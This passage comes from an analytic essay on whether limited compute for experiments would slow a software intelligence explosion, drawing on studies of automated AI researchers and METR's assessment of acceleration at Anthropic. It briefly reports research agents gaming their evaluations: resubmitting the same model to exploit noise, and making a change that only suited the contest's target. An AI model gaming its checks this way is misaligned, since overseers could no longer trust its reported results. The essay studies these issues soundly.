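For example, if a = 0.075 and b = 0.1, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, so using 10,000 times as much compute makes the new design's advantage ten times as large, even without further inventions.

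Extending the measured curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gave a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other changes they included | 2.6 times | Apparently not |

The two changes that help more at larger scale account for more than ten of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency, or 88%. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from a few old ones, which helped more as developers bought more chips.

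The exact figures are weakly supported, because the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also tuned mainly the learning rate, and acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. This is a real concern because Lourie and colleagues found that small models need an extensive search for good settings. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

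Epoch AI largely accepts the argument but thinks better data also explains much of the measured progress. Scale-dependent algorithms alone would not explain why models improved considerably over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Forethought suspects that the study understates the effect of scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain, while two other studies found sevenfold and 20-fold gains that kept growing with compute.

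Using an earlier version of the study, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the Transformer. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion that extrapolate the historical rate may therefore overestimate what research can achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

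*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is lower. With compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. But the paper suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that help at the existing scale, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many they could find.

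Forethought adds that an explosion might begin with far more compute than past researchers had, which could make many new algorithms worthwhile. It concludes that scale dependence could make an explosion more or less likely. Epoch AI's newsletter tentatively suggests that it makes one less likely, but not by enough to rule one out.

An improvement that helps mainly at large scale can still be visible at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's steeper curve in models that would now be tiny. A laboratory that looks for such differences in slope could discover an improvement like the Transformer with small runs, then use a large run to get most of the benefit. An algorithm that does worse than existing ones at every size the laboratory can test would be harder to identify. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviews past advances and finds that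 the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which suggests that small experiments alone would have missed some of them or left researchers unconvinced.

### What still needs a large run

Some problems appear only when a run is long or a model is large. Khatri and colleagues' first reinforcement learning method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a shorter test would not have revealed the problem. The 6.7-billion-parameter run in *Tensor Programs V* repeatedly failed because of numerical errors, even though its settings came from a careful search on a small model.

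Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, so an experiment on a small model that always fails can't show whether the method would work on a larger one. Epoch AI suggests that training a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

| Decision | What small runs can settle |
| --- | --- |
| Learning rate and similar settings | Usually enough to choose them, with the right corrections for size |
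| Number of parameters and tokens | A good estimate, from well-tuned runs at several sizes |
| Network design | Large differences, if the trend is consistent across sizes |
| Training data | Some choices, but loss is a poor guide and rankings can reverse |
| Reinforcement learning method | The likely ceiling, once a run is long enough to show the curve |
| New skills and stability at full scale | Very little |

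The fourth premise is therefore false for many routine improvements, which AI researchers could test in large numbers while a big model trains. The premise remains plausible for new kinds of data, new skills and designs that only help at large scale. To test these, a laboratory may need a trial that uses perhaps a tenth of the full run's compute. In the 116-day example, that trial would occupy the whole cluster for 12 days, or a tenth of the cluster for all 116 days.

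## What automated researchers have achieved on small training runs

AI agents can already run hundreds of small experiments with little help. Their discoveries are relevant to the fourth premise only if those discoveries still work on a much larger model. Few studies have checked this, and the results are mixed.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had a coding agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

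The agent repeatedly edits a single file of training code, trains the model for a fixed time and uses one score to decide what to try next. In the public version of autoresearch, training is limited to about five minutes, so the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour on one chip.

The agent had worked with a 12-layer network. Karpathy then tried the 20 changes on a larger one with 24 layers and, according to *nanochat-d24* (2026), 1.38 billion parameters. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists how long such models take to outperform GPT-2 when they train on eight H100 chips. The changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy repeated the larger run five times, and the average score was well above the target, so the gain was probably real. Apidog, a software company, reports that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours.

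This is good evidence that the improvements transferred, but not that they would transfer to much larger runs. The larger run used roughly a ten-millionth of the compute in the 116-day example. Even within Karpathy's project, a batch size that suited 12-layer models was too small for a 26-layer one.

Some critics said Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for better network designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than an agent, which can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

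### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the best-studied test for automated researchers, began as a contest between people. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) reports that 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Developers later used one of their inventions, a rule for updating weights called Muon, to train large models such as Kimi K2, so an improvement found on a tiny model can also work at large scale.

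Early agents did badly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the contest's steps into tasks. An agent received the code behind one record and tried to match the next. Its score was the share of the human speed-up it recovered, so if people had cut a run from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it scored 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best average was 46%, from an agent given pseudocode and two written descriptions of each human improvement. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human records, it recovered nothing by the third step. The models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now far behind the best.

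Later agents have also set records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week search in May by agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They competed in a version of the contest that counts weight updates instead of time and lets contestants change only the update rule and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent reached the target in 2,930 updates, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. But the agents relied on ideas that people had recently published. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

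In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives a starting point of 3,290 training updates and a human record of 2,600. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726 in almost nine days. That closed 82% of the gap to the human record, twice as much as it had closed after one day. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. The stronger models had mostly the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully, for example by going back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. None found a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect is not convinced that the improvements would help in real model training.

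Agents gain much less when they start from a program that people have already heavily optimized. In July, METR (2026) started six agents from a recent speedrun record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. Prime Intellect's agents had started from a much weaker program, and better methods for it already existed.

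### Faster training code

Anthropic's own test shows the largest speed-ups. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training would speed up far less.

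Production code is far less wasteful. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs and automatic tests to select the best. In 2025, it sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. In the 116-day example, a 1% cut would save about 28 hours.

A faster kernel produces the same results as the old one, so engineers can time it on the large model's own calculations without training the model first. Improvements like this almost entirely avoid the problem of whether gains on small runs transfer to large ones. They also shorten a run without making the successor worse, although a series of 1% gains would take a long time to cut a run from months to weeks.

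### Reducing ten alignment failures

Agents have also improved how models behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes to train the model on one chip.

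Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives a score of 40%, whereas closing 50% on both gives 50%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall.

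For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents overtook the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

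In another experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Agents can therefore experiment on the successor itself instead of a small substitute when short post-training is enough to show an effect. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work for failures that appear only during days of agentic work, because each test would take much longer. They also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

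In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But Anthropic said the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

| Study | Model in the experiments | One experiment | Number of experiments | Gain | On a larger model |
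| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoresearch | 12 layers | about 5 minutes | 700 | 20 useful changes | 11% faster training |
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 million parameters | up to 1 hour | up to 20 per search | at most 46% of the human speed-up | not tested |
| Prime Intellect, May | 124 million | about 10 minutes on eight chips | about 10,000 | 2% fewer updates than the human baseline | not tested |
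| Prime Intellect, August | 124 million | not reported | not reported | 17% fewer updates than at the start | not tested |
| METR, July | 124 million | under 2 minutes of training | about 650 versions by one agent | up to 1.5% faster | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 to 7 billion | about 30 minutes | 1,601 | all ten failures reduced | held at up to 4.7 times the size |
| Anthropic, weak supervision | not reported | not reported | 800 hours of agent work | 97% of the gap | did not transfer cleanly |

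### How hundreds of attempts can mislead

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, because the starting weights, the order of the data and the rounding on the chips all vary. In one set of seven identical runs by Karpathy, four beat GPT-2's score and three did not. An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those that score best will therefore keep some that were only lucky.

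Suppose an agent tests 700 changes once each, that none of them has any effect, and that random variation in the measured speed has a standard deviation of 0.5%. About 16 of the changes will appear to speed up training by at least 1%, and the best will appear to add about 1.6%. The agent can check these 16 by running each another eight times and averaging the new results. This reduces the standard deviation to 0.5% / √8, or about 0.18%, so almost certainly none will still show a gain of 1%. The repeats add 128 runs to the original 700, an increase of 18%.

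This happened in METR's study, where agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make steady progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. Prime Intellect guards against the problem by requiring eight runs with an average slightly better than the target, a result that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Some agents exploit the noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

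Repeating a test can confirm that an improvement is real, but not that it works elsewhere. One of METR's agents stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time in the contest but would be useless in a run without a target loss. The speedrun's maintainer rejected the change as brittle, and judged that only 50 to 60% of the best two agents' total speed-up came from changes worth keeping. Most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", which the maintainer considered less useful for other models.

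Varied tests help prevent this. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. A trial on a larger model is a stricter check. Karpathy expects laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

### Choosing what to scale up

If each large trial used a tenth of the compute of the 116-day run, a laboratory's whole cluster could complete only about 31 in a year, whereas Karpathy's agent ran 700 small experiments in two days. Someone has to choose which ideas to test in large trials, and agents seem to be much worse at this than at running experiments.

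*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgement, whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals and discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. The benchmark uses only the judgements they felt strongly about. People agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

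The model scored 17 percentage points below the human figure, a gap larger than the margin of error, which is about ten points with 92 pairs. But the benchmark measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether agents can anticipate the problems and methods that researchers go on to choose. Experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. They judged the AI proposals that didn't match researchers' choices less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. This suggests that the mismatches weren't generally valuable ideas that people had overlooked.

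Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about smaller decisions. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, however, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

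Poor judgement matters less when experiments are short. Chen and colleagues compared 30 searches that began with a human researcher's idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups achieved similar results. Because experiments took half an hour, the agents quickly learned which ideas worked. They would not get such quick feedback when choosing between two designs that each need a 12-day trial.

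### What faster research does to a nine-month cycle

Suppose a laboratory spends six months on research and then three months on training, so that it produces a model every nine months. If agents make the research ten times as fast and the training takes as long as before:

cycle = 6 / 10 + 3 = 3.6 months

The whole cycle shrinks from 9 months to 3.6, making it 2.5 times as fast. Even instant research would make it only three times as fast, because the three months of training would remain. The part of a process that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole can become, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already met a version of this problem, as its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

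Anthropic's research staff give a lower figure than ten. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of them, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. If research went four times as fast, the cycle would shrink to four and a half months, half its original length.

A laboratory can also do the research for the next model while the current one trains. At the old pace, research would take longer than training, and the laboratory could start a training run every six months. With research ten times as fast, it could start one every three months, as soon as the previous run ends. In those three months, the agents would do as much research as people used to do in 30 months.

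| Arrangement | Time between models | Research for each model, at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stage after the other, old pace | 9 months | 6 months |
| One stage after the other, research ten times as fast | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| Overlapping, old pace | 6 months | 6 months |
| Overlapping, research ten times as fast | 3 months | 30 months |

With overlapping stages, the laboratory finishes models only twice as often as before, but each one uses five times as much research. The laboratory therefore gets the full tenfold increase in research, provided that small experiments are a good enough guide to what works in large training runs and that it has enough chips to run those experiments while a model is training.

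However, overlap slows the recursive loop because each model is finished too late to help design the next run. Its ideas go into the run after that, which ends six months later, compared with 3.6 months when the stages follow one another. The laboratory could avoid most of this trade-off by continuing research during each run, then waiting 18 days before starting the next so that the newest model can contribute ideas.

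## Whether compute for experiments limits the pace

In the nine-month example, agents could do 30 months' worth of research while a model trained, but only if the laboratory had enough chips to test their ideas. Ten times as many ideas need roughly ten times as many tests. If the laboratory has too few chips for those tests, each successor will be only a little better than the last, which is the third premise.

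Twice as many chips let a laboratory run twice as many experiments at once, but each one still takes as long. At five minutes each on one chip, the 700 experiments of Karpathy's agent would use about two and a half chip-days. A single trial with a tenth of the compute of the 116-day run would use 1.16 million chip-days. Agents could therefore run out of chips after a few large trials, with months left and hundreds of ideas untested.

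### How laboratories divide their compute

Outsiders have little information about how much compute goes to experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. At that ratio, a laboratory that used 11.6 million chip-days for the 116-day run would have about 3.9 million for research. That would be enough for three trials at a tenth of full scale, or about 330 at a thousandth. The boundary between research and training is blurred, because a company could count a large trial run as either.

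Anthropic has since proposed that laboratories publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track, and gives a snapshot from inside Anthropic.

Total compute also differs greatly between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and that companies with less compute have a harder time running experiments.

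### Why large experiments are scarce

If an experiment has to be close to the size of a frontier model to be informative, its cost rises with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu write the number of such experiments as:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute and K_tra is the compute used to train frontier models. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the full compute is a good enough guide, x is 1,000.

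Suppose the frontier training run doubles in size while research compute stays the same. Each experiment must also double in size, so the laboratory can run only half as many. If the stock of chips is fixed and the laboratory takes the extra training compute from research, the number of experiments falls further.

In this model, better algorithms do not change the number of frontier experiments a laboratory can run, because they make research compute and training compute more effective by the same proportion. During a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory might therefore have a hundred times as much AI labour but still run no more frontier experiments than before.

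The laboratory could get around this by using better algorithms to shrink its frontier runs instead of making its models stronger. That would free compute for experiments and reduce the compute each one needs. AI researchers might also learn to predict more from small runs, which would raise x. But some improvements help only at large scale, which limits how far x can rise.

### Replacing experiments with thought

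Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of compute by choosing their experiments more carefully and designing smaller ones. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%.

The usual formula for total research effort, F, is:

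F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits research effort no matter how much labour is added.

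The table keeps compute fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and sets research effort to 1 at the start. The last column uses the earlier nine-month example, in which agents provide ten times the labour during a three-month training run. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and that the pace rises in proportion to research effort.

| Substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Efficiency gain during a three-month run, with 10 times the labour |
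| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute does not matter | 10 | 1,000 | 15.6 times |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 266 | 3.3 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 32 | 2.4 times |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 times |
| No substitution (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.3 times |

If σ is 0.5, adding AI labour can never quite double research effort, so it could not raise the gain during a three-month run above 1.7 times, and the third premise would be true. If σ is 2, a thousand times the labour would make research 266 times as fast, and chips would hardly limit the gain.

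Whitfill and Wu also work out what σ means for an intelligence explosion. In their model, algorithms improve at this rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

This is the economic model of research from earlier, with research effort in place of labour, θ in place of δ and φ in place of 1 − β. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, an explosion requires:

- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1
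- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 make φ about −0.01. The first sum is then 1.39, which implies an explosion. The second, with equal weights, is 0.69, which implies that progress would slow down. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ itself to be above 1, in which case even a constant number of human researchers could produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. They also assume that λ is at most 1, so using Chan and colleagues' value is only a rough illustration.

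### What past spending shows

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each they estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. They then fitted this equation:

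ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(pay / price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was σ = 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes, and a limited supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

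The second version of the analysis replaces raw compute with the number of frontier experiments. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

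Random error does not explain the disagreement. With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second, so the intervals lie on opposite sides of 1. The answer depends on the fourth premise, which concerns whether useful experiments have to grow as frontier models do.

Poor data make both estimates fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

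σ may also differ between kinds of improvement. Many routine improvements show up in small runs, so ten times the labour can test far more ideas with little compute. New skills and designs that help only at large scale probably behave more like the second version. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests of how far compute would block the feedback loop. A laboratory could, for instance, give similar teams very different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

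### The strength of the feedback loop

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, treat experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their model has two feedback loops. In one, the existing algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or staff if:

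a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The letter a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further algorithmic improvement, b is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and c is the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic improvement.

If a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.75, the total, a + bc, is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiment compute halves c, the total falls to 0.8 and progress slows. The elasticities can change over time, so progress may accelerate while there is plenty of spare compute and stop accelerating once the chips are fully used. Shortages of human labour, training data or the compute for running AI researchers could have the same effect.

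Cunningham and his co-authors apply the model by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They tentatively estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, productivity would double every eight points instead of every five.

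The 9% is an average over a period when the effect was growing, so the current figure may be higher. The co-authors call the calculation rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence from inside a laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

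METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of progress since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
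| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview model, raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to the benchmarks it uses internally.

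According to the same analysis, Mythos Preview might have improved so much because it was unusually large, in which case the faster pace might not last. METR had access to Anthropic's training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

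If Anthropic's generations lasted as long as before, each must have brought nearly twice the previous gain on the index. That would be evidence against a strict version of the third premise. But METR's public figures do not distinguish larger gains per generation from shorter generations, and they mainly cover tasks with clear answers.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding bears on experiment compute, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers, and Mowshowitz reports that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its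 compute between capabilities and safety.

### The part played by extra experiment compute

Training compute and experiment compute can grow at different rates. Anthropic could have kept its training compute on its earlier trend while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments, so METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do exactly that. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

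software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This is the case in which σ is exactly 1. If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. But one more unit of compute is now more useful than before, because there are more ideas to test:

benefit of one more unit of compute ∝ 0.45 × (labour / compute)^0.55

If the price of compute and the value of progress have not changed, the laboratory should add compute until the ratio of labour to compute returns to its old value. Since labour has doubled, that means doubling experiment compute, which multiplies the pace of progress by another 2^0.45 = 1.37. Together, the two doublings make progress twice as fast.

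On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Applying the same split to the 80% that METR credits to AI gives the following breakdown of a doubling in pace:

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Effect on pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labour | 44% | 1.36 times |
| Extra experiment compute | 36% | 1.28 times |
| Other factors | 20% | 1.15 times |
| Total | 100% | 2 times |

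AI's share falls below half, as Tadepalli claims. The share would be larger if AI were also credited with the extra spending on experiments, which it arguably caused. But the smaller figure is the better guide to a software intelligence explosion, because the laboratory would have a fixed stock of chips and could not keep expanding its experiments.

METR's interviews provide some support for the argument. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who was no longer held back by code and was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

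The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it. Experiment compute was presumably already growing before October 2025, so it would have to be well above its old trend to explain an acceleration.

Extra compute may also become more expensive as a laboratory uses more of it, because the laboratory has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost of the next unit rose 2.5-fold each time compute use doubled, labour would account for about 80% of the joint effect of labour and compute under the formula, instead of 55%. A yearly record of Anthropic's experiment compute would largely settle the question.

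Tadepalli thinks his argument favours regulations that restrict research compute. In the formula, halving experiment compute would slow software progress by 27%. If labour and compute were complements and AI had made labour abundant, halving compute would nearly halve the pace.

The dispute also affects Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met only if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

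### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress despite limited compute for experiments, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

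Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

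The second step calculates how much more labour is needed for faster algorithmic progress. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so if compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. The next table compares this with Greenblatt's weights and with Tadepalli's assumption that compute grows along with labour.

| Assumption | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
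| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, compute on trend | 4 times | 9 times |
| Greenblatt's weights, compute on trend | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Compute grows in step with labour | 2 times | 3 times |

Cotra adds that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI must therefore help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra suggests that today's researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

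Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive with internal models, according to Cotra. Other estimates are lower. The company's March survey gave a median of four times for Mythos Preview, and Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought even that very unlikely. METR's Kwa (2026) based an estimate on Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

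These estimates also indicate how much compute the experiments used. Suppose algorithmic progress has tripled, and labour and experiment compute have equal weight. If labour is ten times its old level, experiment compute need not have risen above its trend. If labour is only four times as high, experiment compute must be 2.25 times its trend. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore more plausible the less one trusts the staff's reports.

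Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a shortage of experiment compute could slow this down. In the same equation, if experiment compute stays on its old trend, each further doubling of algorithmic progress requires another fourfold increase in labour, and more as ideas become harder to find. More capable AI might supply that labour, but if compute and labour are complements, even a much larger increase in labour would not be enough.

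### Another explanation for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. On the public Epoch index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's pace showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have received the same boost from reasoning training about a year later.

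This would help explain why METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers. If AI research agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the first, the leading models might now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. According to nostalgebraist, each company's pace of improvement has instead doubled once, at a different time.

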